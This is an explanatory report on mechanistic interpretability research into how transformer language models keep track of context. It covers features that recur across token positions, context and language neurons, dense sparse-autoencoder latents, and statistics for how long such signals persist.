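# Features that recur across token positions, and how transformers keep track of context

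## What it means for a feature to be active at many token positions

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and nearly all large ones are transformers. A transformer processes text in pieces called tokens and computes long lists of numbers for each one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, have found that some patterns in these lists correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as that it is in French, that it is computer code, or that the person just mentioned is a woman. Such a pattern is called a feature, and the same feature is often active at many token positions in one text.

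To predict the next word, a transformer has to use what came earlier in the text, and its design allows two different ways of doing so. It could keep the relevant context available at every position, or it could leave each piece of information at the position where it first came up and retrieve it when a prediction depends on it. Recurring features are evidence about which of these happens, but interpreting that evidence takes some knowledge of how transformers work.

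### How a transformer processes a text

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. Each token starts as a vector, called its embedding, which passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack in terms that later work has largely adopted. Each position has one running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

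Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions. With h(t, ℓ) for the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ, and leaving out a rescaling step, these are:

h′(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + Attn( h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1) )

h(t, ℓ) = h′(t, ℓ) + MLP( h′(t, ℓ) )

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work side by side. In the decoder-only transformers that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out step by step, a head working for position t compares the vector there with the vector at every position up to and including t. It turns the comparisons into weights a(t, j) that add up to one, and then adds this sum to the residual stream at t:

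Σ a(t, j) · W_O W_V h(j, ℓ−1), over all j ≤ t

The attention weights determine which positions the head copies from, while the matrices W_V and W_O determine what it copies and the directions in which it writes the result. Positions after t don't affect the result.

The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, multiplies the vector at a single position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. It does this separately at each position, so the MLP at position 40 can use information from position 39 only if attention has already brought it over. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position t into probabilities for the token at t+1.

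Elhage and colleagues first consider a transformer with no layers, which shows how much depends on attention. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but little beyond such pairs.

### Why one direction can mean the same thing at every position

All these matrices are the same at every position. Suppose that one unit in the MLP of layer 10 raises the odds of French words, and that it responds to how far the incoming vector extends along some direction d. The unit uses the same d at position 7 and at position 700. If a lower layer wrote "French" along d at one position and along a different direction at the next, the unit would respond only at the first. Training therefore favours having a direction stand for the same property at every position. This argument concerns only what is efficient for the network, and measurement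 is needed to tell whether a given direction keeps its meaning throughout a long text.

### Nothing moves sideways within a layer

The vectors on the right-hand side of the two equations all come from the layer below, at positions 1 to t. They do not include h(t−1, ℓ), the previous position's output at the same layer, so a layer cannot pass its result directly to the next position. Elhage and colleagues remark that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, but this persistence is through the layers at one position, not along the text. If a feature is active at positions 10, 11 and 12 of layer 8, either the network computed it afresh at each position, or attention brought it there from lower layers, or (presumably the usual case) attention brought some of the information needed and an MLP computed the feature from it.

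A recurrent neural network, the older design for sequences, instead has one hidden state and updates it at every token, s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the new input. The output depends only on the current state. As *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) points out, such a network cannot go back and recalculate, so that single vector has to hold everything relevant from the past. If the output at token 500 depends on the text being French, the state must have kept that information through every update since the language became clear. A transformer doesn't have to carry information forward this way, because the vectors at earlier positions all remain available.

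Keeping track of context is harder when each update depends on the result of the last one. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that when an update needs both the previous state and the new input, the new state must be at least one layer higher than the old one. A long chain of such updates eventually runs out of layers. Well before that, the result is too high for the lower layers at later positions to use. In their example, a man takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Lepori and colleagues, whose work on the model Gemma 2 9B they retell, found that the word "bank" was ambiguous in the lower layers and represented as a river bank only in higher ones. The lower layers at later tokens can't use that result, and when a question about a cash machine follows, "bank" can go back to meaning a financial institution.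 Mozer and colleagues got this reversal from Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025 and add that newer models are much less prone to it.

Sometimes a chain of updates reduces to one function of all the inputs, so a transformer can compute the state directly, without computing the intermediate ones. The language of a passage seems like an easy case, because a head can gather evidence from all the earlier words at once and their order hardly matters. The position of the pieces after a hundred chess moves is harder. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) restates the theoretical result that a transformer of fixed depth cannot express state tracking in general as sequences grow, assuming that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are distinct, as most theorists believe.

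This limit applies to standard transformers, not to all language models. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a design in which the upper layers at each token also receive the previous token's final state. Two versions of this design were trained on parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, using strings of at most 40 bits. Both were right every time on 256-bit strings, while a standard transformer with the same number of layers stayed at chance. The discussion below concerns standard transformers.

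### Features, neurons and latents

Here, a feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents some property of the text. It is active at a token position when the vector there has a large enough component in that direction. Barez and colleagues also require that the feature's activity predict the property, and that changing the activity change the model's behaviour accordingly. They treat the idea that properties correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, with known exceptions.

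A neuron is one unit in the middle of an MLP, where the nonlinear function applies. Its activation is a single number, its value at one token position, though the plural "activations" often means the whole vector at a position. Some neurons respond to one recognisable feature, but many respond to several unrelated ones. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons.

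To pull the features apart, researchers train a second, smaller network on the model's vectors, a sparse autoencoder or SAE. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write it as:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the model's vector at one position and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The SAE computes x̂ from f, a much longer vector (16,384 entries is a common size) in which the function σ sets almost every entry to zero. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping only a few entries of f above zero. Each entry of f is a latent, the SAE's candidate for a feature. The matching column of W_dec is the latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active.

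Nothing in these equations refers to a neighbouring position. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts from the fact that a standard SAE encodes each token independently, even though the vector x already contains information from the preceding text. If a latent is active on forty tokens in a row, the SAE has computed that activation forty separate times, with no pressure to be consistent. A long run is therefore decent evidence of continuity in the model itself. A gap in a run is weaker evidence of a break in that continuity, because the SAE may have produced the gap. Two common SAE variants show how this can happen.

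The older TopK method keeps the k largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), instead keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so one token may get a single latent and another more than eighty. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, and a latent counts as active wherever its value exceeds the threshold. The batch links tokens only through the shared limit of n × k values, and according to *Priors in Time* (2025), the method still amounts to assuming that the codes for different tokens are statistically independent.

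A faint signal that lasts for a whole passage can thus stay below the threshold at most positions while the direction remains in the model's vectors. Some studies therefore ignore the threshold and measure the projection, which is how far the vector extends along the decoder direction. Sun and colleagues do this to look for latents that track position.

Matryoshka SAEs address a different distortion, which arises because the pressure to use few latents in an ordinary SAE works against general ones. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) studied a small model of children's stories and found a latent active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In a larger dictionary, its counterpart stopped responding to "Lily" because a separate latent covered that name. Anyone who followed this latent through a story about Lily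 would see its activity stop at her name, and might attribute the gap to the model when it came from the dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once, and each smaller one has to reconstruct the input without help from the larger ones. The early latents therefore have to capture general properties, while the later ones are free to specialise.

### Tools for reading and changing features

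This report often uses four other terms. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property, such as the language of the text, from the model's vectors. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation to see what the model does worse without it. Steering adds a direction to the vectors to see how the output changes. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for one text, which active features raised or lowered which later features and outputs.

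Probes, ablation, steering and attribution graphs support different conclusions. An accurate probe shows that the information is present but, as Ferrando and colleagues emphasise, not that the model uses it. Ablation and steering do provide evidence about use, though a crude ablation can push the vectors outside the range the model normally encounters, which makes the damage hard to interpret. Attribution graphs have an important limitation here. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing such computations explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace.

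### How a feature can recur

Consider this short passage:

> Marie reached the bank at nine. « Il fait froid ce matin », she told the guard. He held the door of the bank open for her.

The word "bank" occurs twice, and a feature for that word would be active at both places and nowhere between. This is recurrence of the least informative sort. Both positions start from the same embedding, and even a network without attention would show it. (A feature for the financial sense of "bank" would be another matter, as the fisherman's case showed.)

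A feature for French would be active at every token from "Il" to "matin". Some of these words identify the language by themselves, but others, such as the two-letter "Ce", hardly do. Strong activity at "Ce" suggests that the model has used information from neighbouring positions. Researchers have found both single neurons and SAE latents that stay active over whole passages in this way.

A feature can also be active at scattered positions. A feature for female reference, for example, would be active at "Marie", "she" and "her", but inactive over the long stretches between them. The information may be absent there, or it may be present in a form that does not activate this feature.

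Some quantities change at every token. The distance from the start of the sentence, for example, goes up by one with each token and resets after the full stop. Sun and colleagues found directions in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, whose projection tracks this distance, and others that track the distance from the start of the paragraph or of the whole text. Within a layer, a position cannot take the previous token's new count and add one, so each position has to compute its own value. An attention head that locates the last full stop could in principle supply that value in one step, so this is another chain of updates that reduces to a single function.

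### Held everywhere or looked up

In the standing representation account, information about the context is present at every position, whether or not the next prediction there depends on it. In the retrieval on demand account, the information stays at a few positions, and attention reads it only where a prediction needs it. Both accounts rely on attention to move the information, since no other part of a transformer moves information between positions. They differ on when this happens and how many positions end up with a copy.

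There are reasons to expect a transformer to copy information to many positions, and reasons to expect it to leave information where it is and retrieve it through attention. An MLP works only with what is at its own position, so information that bears on nearly every prediction would be useful at every position. Sun and colleagues suggest that because position in the text is always relevant, the model might keep it in a consistent direction in every vector. But the residual stream has limited room. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions to carry their results. Copying every fact about a long text to every position would waste much of that room, since attention can still retrieve the originals. Mozer and colleagues likewise describe transformers as keeping the whole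 history and often waiting to select what matters until they need it.

A model can fail to keep a running record of the context, or fail to look up earlier text when it needs it. Two examples from a guessing game seem to show one failure of each kind. A fast version of Gemini 3 was asked to think of a number and answer only "higher" or "lower". Its answers implied that the number was below 60, then below 41, and then above 70, so it apparently had neither chosen a number nor kept a record of the permitted range. A version that reasons in writing before it answers chose 42 and wrote it down. When the user guessed 42, it answered "lower", although the number was in its input and available for lookup. These examples are suggestive at best, since the same wrong answer can have several internal causes.

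The two accounts make sharper predictions about what happens inside the network. In the last sentence about Marie, the model has to predict "her" at the word "for", so it needs the information that a woman was mentioned. If the representation is standing, a probe should also be able to read this information at "door", "of" and "the", where it doesn't help predict the next word. If the model retrieves the information on demand, the probe should succeed at "Marie" and "she", fail at most of the tokens that follow, and succeed again at "for". A standing representation should also involve attention heads that collect context at every position, whereas under retrieval on demand, attention should suddenly concentrate on "Marie" or "she" when the model reaches "for".

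Suppose an experimenter then blocks attention from "for" back to those two words. On the retrieval account, the prediction should get much worse, because the information is stored nowhere else. If the model keeps a standing representation, the damage should be milder, because "for" can still attend to the copies at "door" and "open". This second prediction is somewhat uncertain, because a head that always attends to the original words would lose the information even if copies existed. The ablation result is therefore best interpreted alongside the probe. Erasing the information from "door", "of" and "the" should change nothing if the model looks it up at "Marie", but could worsen the prediction if later positions get their context from those copies.

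The language of a text is a poor test of whether a model keeps a standing representation of context or retrieves it only when needed, although it is the usual example. Almost every prediction in a French paragraph depends on the fact that it is French, so a model that retrieved this fact only when needed would do so at almost every token. The feature would then be active in the same unbroken run we would expect from a standing representation. Distinguishing the two accounts requires positions where a piece of context has been established but isn't needed for the prediction.

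## Neurons and features found to fire throughout a passage

Much of the early work on features that stay active throughout a passage was about languages, because text in a known language is easy to collect. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such features in seven models of the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found single neurons, which they called context neurons, that are active on nearly all tokens of one kind of text and on little else.

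### Context neurons for French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing. A k-sparse probe can use at most k of the neurons in a layer, whereas an ordinary probe can use all of them. With k = 1, training the probe means searching for the one neuron that best separates, say, French from everything else. For properties of whole passages, they averaged each neuron's activation over a sequence and trained the probe on the averages. A neuron that responds strongly to French nouns and ignores all other words might score as well on this measure as one that is active on every French word, so they also recorded the activation at each token.

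The search found neurons for French, code in the programming language Go and documents from the US patent office, among others. The Go neuron, in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model, suggests that such neurons could help the model distinguish the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but this neuron is active on it only in Go. The token's embedding is the same in every language, so attention must have brought the evidence for Go from elsewhere in the file.

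To find out whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set them to zero one at a time, at every token, and measured the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text. Loss rose on the kind of text the neuron fires on and hardly changed on other kinds. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one raised it by only 0.2%. The larger model may make just as much use of the fact that a text is French, but have more neurons carrying that information, so removing one has less effect.

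The exceptions are more informative about how a model keeps track of context. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside code comments. A comment in the middle of a Go file is close to the test we want, because the model will need to know the language again a few lines later, but the English words of the comment mostly don't depend on it. If these neurons were the model's standing record of the programming language, they should stay active through the comment. Their inactivity fits somewhat better with the model retrieving the language when it needs it, though other neurons could also hold the record, and only a probe on the comment's tokens could settle that. The French neuron shows the opposite pattern. It is active on French names and other words closely tied to France even in text that isn't French, so the word itself seems to be enough to activate it.

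These neurons appear to respond to only one thing, but Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. Proving it would require defining what counts as French and searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

### What later layers do with a German neuron

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) worked out how later layers use a context neuron in the smallest Pythia model. They studied neuron 669 in layer 3, whose activation separates German from English with an F1 score of 0.97 (1 means no misses and no false alarms). Holding the neuron at its average value for English text raised the loss on German by more than 10%.

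A neuron can affect the prediction directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. To separate the two, Quirke and colleagues ran the model normally and stored the outputs of all later layers. They then ran it again without the neuron but with the stored outputs put back in, so any remaining damage to the prediction had to come from the direct effect. Reversing the procedure gave the indirect effect.

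The German neuron has large direct and indirect effects. It directly raises the odds of common German tokens and has almost no effect on common English ones. Its indirect effect comes through neurons in later layers. Some of these detect the beginning of a token sequence that is common in German and raise the odds of its continuation, but only if the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call this a contextual n-gram (an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens). They tested 189 three-token sequences, each placed after twenty random but common German tokens, so that the preceding text gave no useful information except its language. Without the German neuron, the typical loss on these sequences more than doubled. They had picked sequences for which the neuron mattered, so this figure doesn't describe German n-grams in general.

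Early in training, the model could already predict these sequences without the neuron. It gradually came to depend on the neuron, but its predictions of the sequences barely improved as it did. Quirke and colleagues speculate that requiring German reduces interference, because many n-grams share the same neurons and the requirement keeps unrelated text from activating them. They also found 229 neurons that separated German from English well (an F1 score of at least 0.85) at some point in training. Most soon lost this ability, and removing them had no noticeable effect on the loss at any stage, so a neuron can evidently track the language of a text accurately even when the model barely uses it.

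Context-sensitive neurons also exist in the very first layer, where researchers found them from the weights alone.

### Neurons that follow position

In 2015, before transformers existed, Karpathy and colleagues described neurons in recurrent networks that tracked line length, brackets and quotation marks. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis cite this work in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), their study of OPT, a family of transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They noticed that some neurons were active only at the first few positions, whatever the text, and then looked for others whose activity depends on position.

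For each neuron they computed the mutual information between position and activity, which measures how much one learns about whether the neuron is active from knowing the position. With f(p) for the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, f for its average over all T positions, and T = 2048, this is:

I = (1/T) · Σ [ f(p) log( f(p)/f ) + (1 − f(p)) log( (1 − f(p))/(1 − f) ) ], over all p

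A neuron that is equally likely to be active at every position scores zero. One that is always active in the first half of the window and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05 on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code.

In the smaller models, many of these neurons switch on and off at regular intervals. The second layer of the smallest model has ten whose patterns are shifted copies of one another, and all ten are needed to cover every position. In the larger models, none of the neurons follow this kind of pattern. They mark broader ranges instead, such as everything after a certain point, which Voita and colleagues take as a sign that larger models rely less on exact position.

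Position neurons clearly recur across tokens, but they are weak evidence about how transformers keep track of context. OPT adds a position vector to every token's embedding, so attention doesn't need to supply that information. But Voita and colleagues also trained a variant without position vectors, and it still developed strong position neurons, though only of the broader sort. In that model, position information can only come from attention, because the embeddings contain none.

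### An entropy score for language neurons

Finding context neurons one at a time doesn't tell us how many there are. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a score that ranks every neuron in a model.

1. Run the model on text in each of several languages and count how often the neuron is active. Let p(k) be the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero.
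2. Divide each share by the sum of all of them, q(k) = p(k) / Σ p(j), so that the results add up to one.
3. Compute the entropy of these numbers, LAPE = −Σ q(k) log q(k).

The entropy is low when one or two languages account for nearly all of the neuron's activity. For example, suppose a neuron is active on 40% of French tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of four other languages. These rates sum to 0.44, so q is about 0.909 for French and 0.023 for each of the others. French contributes 0.087 to the entropy and the other four together contribute 0.344, for a total of about 0.43 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron equally active in all five languages has an entropy of log 5, or about 1.61 nats.

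The division in step 2 removes information about how active a neuron is overall. A neuron active on 0.4% of French tokens and 0.01% of the others would also score 0.43, although it could hardly be tracking the language of a passage. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and keep only those whose p(k) exceeds a minimum in at least one language. The minimum is the 95th percentile of all p(k) values in the model. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, it was 0.515, so the French neuron would fail, and every neuron that passes is active on more than half of the tokens in some language.

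That doesn't show how the activity is spread along a text. The score doesn't depend on token order, so a neuron that stays active through one unbroken half of a passage can get the same score as one that switches on and off throughout. If a neuron were active on each token independently with probability 0.55, its runs would average only about two tokens.

When Tang and colleagues set the neurons for one language to zero, the models' predictions got worse mainly in that language. They also had GPT-4 grade the 70-billion-parameter model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score for Chinese fell from 4.30 to 2.46 when the Chinese neurons were removed, but only to 4.18 when randomly chosen neurons were removed. Similar languages were harder to separate. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, and removing the French neurons hurt performance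 in Spanish.

The location of these neurons seems to depend on the model. In LLaMA-2 70B they cluster near the bottom and the top, with about 7,000 in the second layer and only about 100 in each layer from 5 to 47. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to 21 languages in four newer models and found few of these neurons in the early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B most were in layers 17 to 28. Related languages again overlapped, most strikingly Swedish and Danish, which shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Languages in non-Latin scripts had more neurons and shared few of them with Latin-script languages. Tibetan had 1,492, while English had only 61. Tang and colleagues, who saw the same shortage for English, suggest that the dominant language in the training data needs fewer neurons of its own. The shortage may also come from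 the score, because a neuron that helps with English but is often active in other languages gets a high entropy and is excluded.

Gurgurov and colleagues then tried to change the language in which Llama 3.1 answers. They asked six simple questions in every language (such as "What is your name?"), switched off the neurons for the language of the question, and added the usual activation of the neurons for another language. The model answered in the intended language 42% of the time when they used the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, and 55% with the lowest 5%. They did not examine how fluent these answers were. Because the intervention changes a neuron by the same amount at every position, it shows that the neurons affect the output language, but not whether their activity is needed everywhere or only at the position where the model picks the next word.

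*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the score to programming languages, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applied it to SAE latents instead of neurons. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, the SAE paper found language latents in the middle and later layers as well. That paper also notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the term "language-associated", which is perhaps a better name than "language-specific".

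### Latents that are active on a large share of all tokens

Some SAE latents are active on a large share of tokens, even though an SAE uses only a few latents per token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, examined the most frequently active latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found the same ones across SAEs trained in different ways. The most frequent, active on about 40% of tokens, gets stronger towards the end of the text. The next, at about 35%, is stronger towards the beginning. A third, at about 30%, has its large values at the first token, and a fourth, at about 20%, relates to repetition. The first two would probably be active more often if the TopK rule didn't cut off their lower values.

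Many researchers suspected that such dense latents, usually defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, were by-products of how SAEs are trained, and some added training penalties to get rid of them. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the model's vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, though it should have had about as many as before if the training procedure itself produced them. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents instead, and the new SAE learned dense latents again. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

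This is good evidence that dense latents come from something in the model's vectors, but it doesn't show that each one stands for a single property. Sun and colleagues think some may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. Dense latents are also active together so often that an SAE could reconstruct the vectors equally well from blends of the true directions.

Most of the very dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, which OpenAI had also seen in GPT-2. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. For latent i it is the largest value, over all other latents j, of

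cos( enc(i), enc(j) ) · cos( dec(i), dec(j) )

where enc and dec are a latent's encoder and decoder vectors and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If both cosines are close to −1, the product is close to 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The likely reason is that a latent can't be negative. A quantity that varies in both directions from zero therefore takes two latents, one for each side. Anyone who follows a dense latent through a text should keep this in mind, because a point where one latent stops and its partner starts may look like one feature replacing another when a single quantity has merely changed sign.

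### What the dense latents track

Some dense latents are the position-tracking directions mentioned earlier. To find them, Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. For every dense latent, they calculated the rank correlation between the projection onto its decoder direction and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They counted a latent as tracking position if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below -0.4. Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph are mostly found before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not react when Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks for formatting, so it apparently tracks actual paragraphs rather than line-break characters. Dense latents thus go beyond the position neurons in OPT, because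 the distance from the start of a paragraph depends on the content of the text.

Other dense latents fire often but don't stay active for long stretches. In the early layers, some are active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so they switch on and off from word to word. In layer 25, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the odds of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another 40% lie largely in directions that barely affect the final matrix's output. At least one pair of these affects how certain the model's predictions are. The model rescales each vector before applying the final matrix, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks the other components and evens out the probabilities. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair, the predictions became more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. High density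 alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is carrying context forward.

Sun and colleagues measured the average length of a latent's runs, the stretches of consecutive tokens on which it is active, and compared it with the length expected if the latent switched on and off at random with the same density. Some latents in the middle layers have long runs that token position doesn't explain. These are the best candidates in Gemma for a lasting representation of what a passage is about.

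### Latents whose meaning seems to depend on the text

Nobody can say what these latents mean in general. One opposing pair in layer 12 divides a text about a casino into facts about the casino and the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separates healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues had a language model describe one of the two latents from five examples at a time. The descriptions were specific when the examples came from a single text, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, but vague when they came from different texts, such as lists of related items.

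They suggest that the pair works like a register, a storage slot that indicates which of the current text's main ideas is active but stands for different ideas in different texts. They call such latents context-binding. (Researchers have reported a related effect in dialogues, where the meaning of a direction can shift as the conversation goes on.)

To test the idea, the researchers took a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases in it on which each latent of a pair had been active for five or more tokens in a row. The model then continued the text three times, once without steering and once steered towards each latent. To steer it, they removed any component along the pair from the vector at the last token, then added one latent's direction at twice the strength it had shown earlier in that text. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each continuation as closer to one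 latent's phrases, closer to the other's, or unclear. When steering changed the classification, the change was in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% of the time for one in layer 12.

Sun and colleagues then had the continuations judged against phrases on which the same latents had been active in other texts. For the eleven pairs that did best in the steering test, between 53.1% and 79.8% of these verdicts were unclear, compared with between 2.4% and 5.1% when the phrases came from the same text.

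The steering result is the stronger evidence. It shows that the directions influence what the model writes next, in a way related to the topics of the text. The jump in unclear verdicts is harder to interpret. A continuation about a casino has little in common with phrases about healthcare whatever the latent means, so a judge might well find the comparison unclear even if the latent had one abstract meaning in both texts, such as "background" as opposed to "latest events". Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out a general meaning too abstract for anyone to recognise. They also note that descriptions of any SAE latent tend to become more specific when all the examples come from one text, and that they haven't demonstrated a binding mechanism. In total, they have explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

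The experiment changed the vector only at the last position, while the model was generating text. The long runs show that the signal is also present at many earlier positions. Even if the register idea is right, neither result shows whether the model uses the signal at those earlier positions.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers usually decide what a feature means by reading the passages that activate it most, but this can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in an early layer of the smallest Pythia model that responds to a wide range of unrelated word pairs, such as "prime factors". But in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would think the neuron detected a single German word fragment.

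When a feature is persistent, the examples that activate it most strongly are a particularly bad sample, because they leave out the long stretches of moderate activity that make it persistent. The GPT-2 latent for the first token is active on nearly a third of all tokens, but its highest values are all at position one, so a list of top examples would show only first tokens. OpenAI could find no meaning in the smaller values and suspects that they are interference. Looking at the full range of activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the French neuron, at least reveals that there is weaker activity to explain.

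Even a complete record of where a feature is active doesn't show what the model does with it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of short research notes, describes two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of MLPs across several layers. Both features respond to the word "green" and to talk about green things. The examples that activate them most strongly look alike, and so do the output tokens they promote. When the model is asked for the colour of grass, both are active on the same token. Suppressing one changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other has no effect.

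The two features have different effects because they feed into different later features. The one that made no difference feeds into features for the hexadecimal codes that stand for colours in web pages. When the question is about the hex value of green, suppressing this feature does change the answer, from the code for green to the code for blue. The other feature feeds into features for naming colours in general.

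Anthropic checked how common the problem is using ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, with 0 being a perfect score and 0.5 being chance. Given only the strongest examples, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. When it could also see which tokens and later features each candidate affects, its score improved to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

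## Measuring how long a feature's signal lasts

Sun and colleagues counted the consecutive tokens on which a latent is active. The resulting length depends partly on the SAE's threshold, so researchers have turned to statistics that compare the model's vectors at different distances along a text. Some of these statistics use whole vectors and need no SAE, while others follow the direction of a single feature.

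### Similarity between whole vectors

*Priors in Time*, which argued that SAEs treat tokens as independent, also measured how far from independent the vectors are. *Priors in Time* used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and texts from the Pile, an English collection of web pages, books, academic papers and code. One of its statistics is autocorrelation, the similarity between a signal and an earlier part of itself. For the vector x(t) at position t and the vector τ tokens before it, this is the cosine of the angle between them:

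A(t, τ) = cos( x(t), x(t−τ) )

The distance τ is called the lag. A signal is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position, so that the correlation between two positions depends only on the lag. The paper computed A at evenly spaced positions for lags from 5 to 20 and found that the same lag gives noticeably different values at different positions, so the vectors are not stationary. A stationary signal can still last a long time. This would happen if a feature lost a tenth of its strength at every token and new words replenished it at a steady rate.

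For comparison, the paper constructed a stationary surrogate, an artificial version of the data with no dependence on position, by replacing each entry in the table of similarities between all pairs of positions with the average for its lag. The real data differ visibly from this surrogate, which is good evidence that correlations change along a text. The difference doesn't show whether the correlations are strong or long-lasting, because the surrogate has the same average correlation at each lag by construction. The raw cosines don't show this either, because the vectors in a layer usually share a large component, so even vectors from unrelated texts tend to have a positive cosine.

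A second statistic concerns how much of a vector the earlier vectors can account for. The paper centred the vectors by subtracting an average over texts, took the w vectors before position t, and found the combination of them that comes closest to x(t). With c(t, w) for that combination, the explained share is:

share(t, w) = Σ var( c_d(t, w) ) / Σ var( x_d(t) ), over all dimensions d

where var is the variance across texts. With 500 tokens of context, the share reaches up to 80%.

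Here, "explained" means only that a share of x(t) can be written as a combination of earlier vectors. The calculation uses x(t) itself to choose the best combination, so this share is larger than what could have been predicted from the earlier vectors alone. Any large set of vectors also covers much of the space, whatever text it comes from. Gemma's vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random vectors would account for 500/2304, or about 22%, of another random vector. Real vectors favour certain directions in every text, so 500 of them from an unrelated document would probably account for more. Only the part of the 80% that unrelated text can't match reflects this text's context.

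### Vectors from different texts grow apart

The third statistic in *Priors in Time* estimates intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary. It compares vectors from the same position in many different texts, after scaling each to length one. The paper gives it as a formula on a matrix of inner products, which reduces to:

D(t) = 1 / average of cos²( x_a(t), x_b(t) ), over all pairs of different texts a and b

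To see why this counts directions, let λ_1, λ_2 and so on be the shares of the vectors' total squared length along each of a set of perpendicular directions. D estimates 1 / Σ λ_i². If the vectors spread equally over four directions, each share is 0.25 and D is 4. If one direction has 70% and three others have 10% each, D is 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

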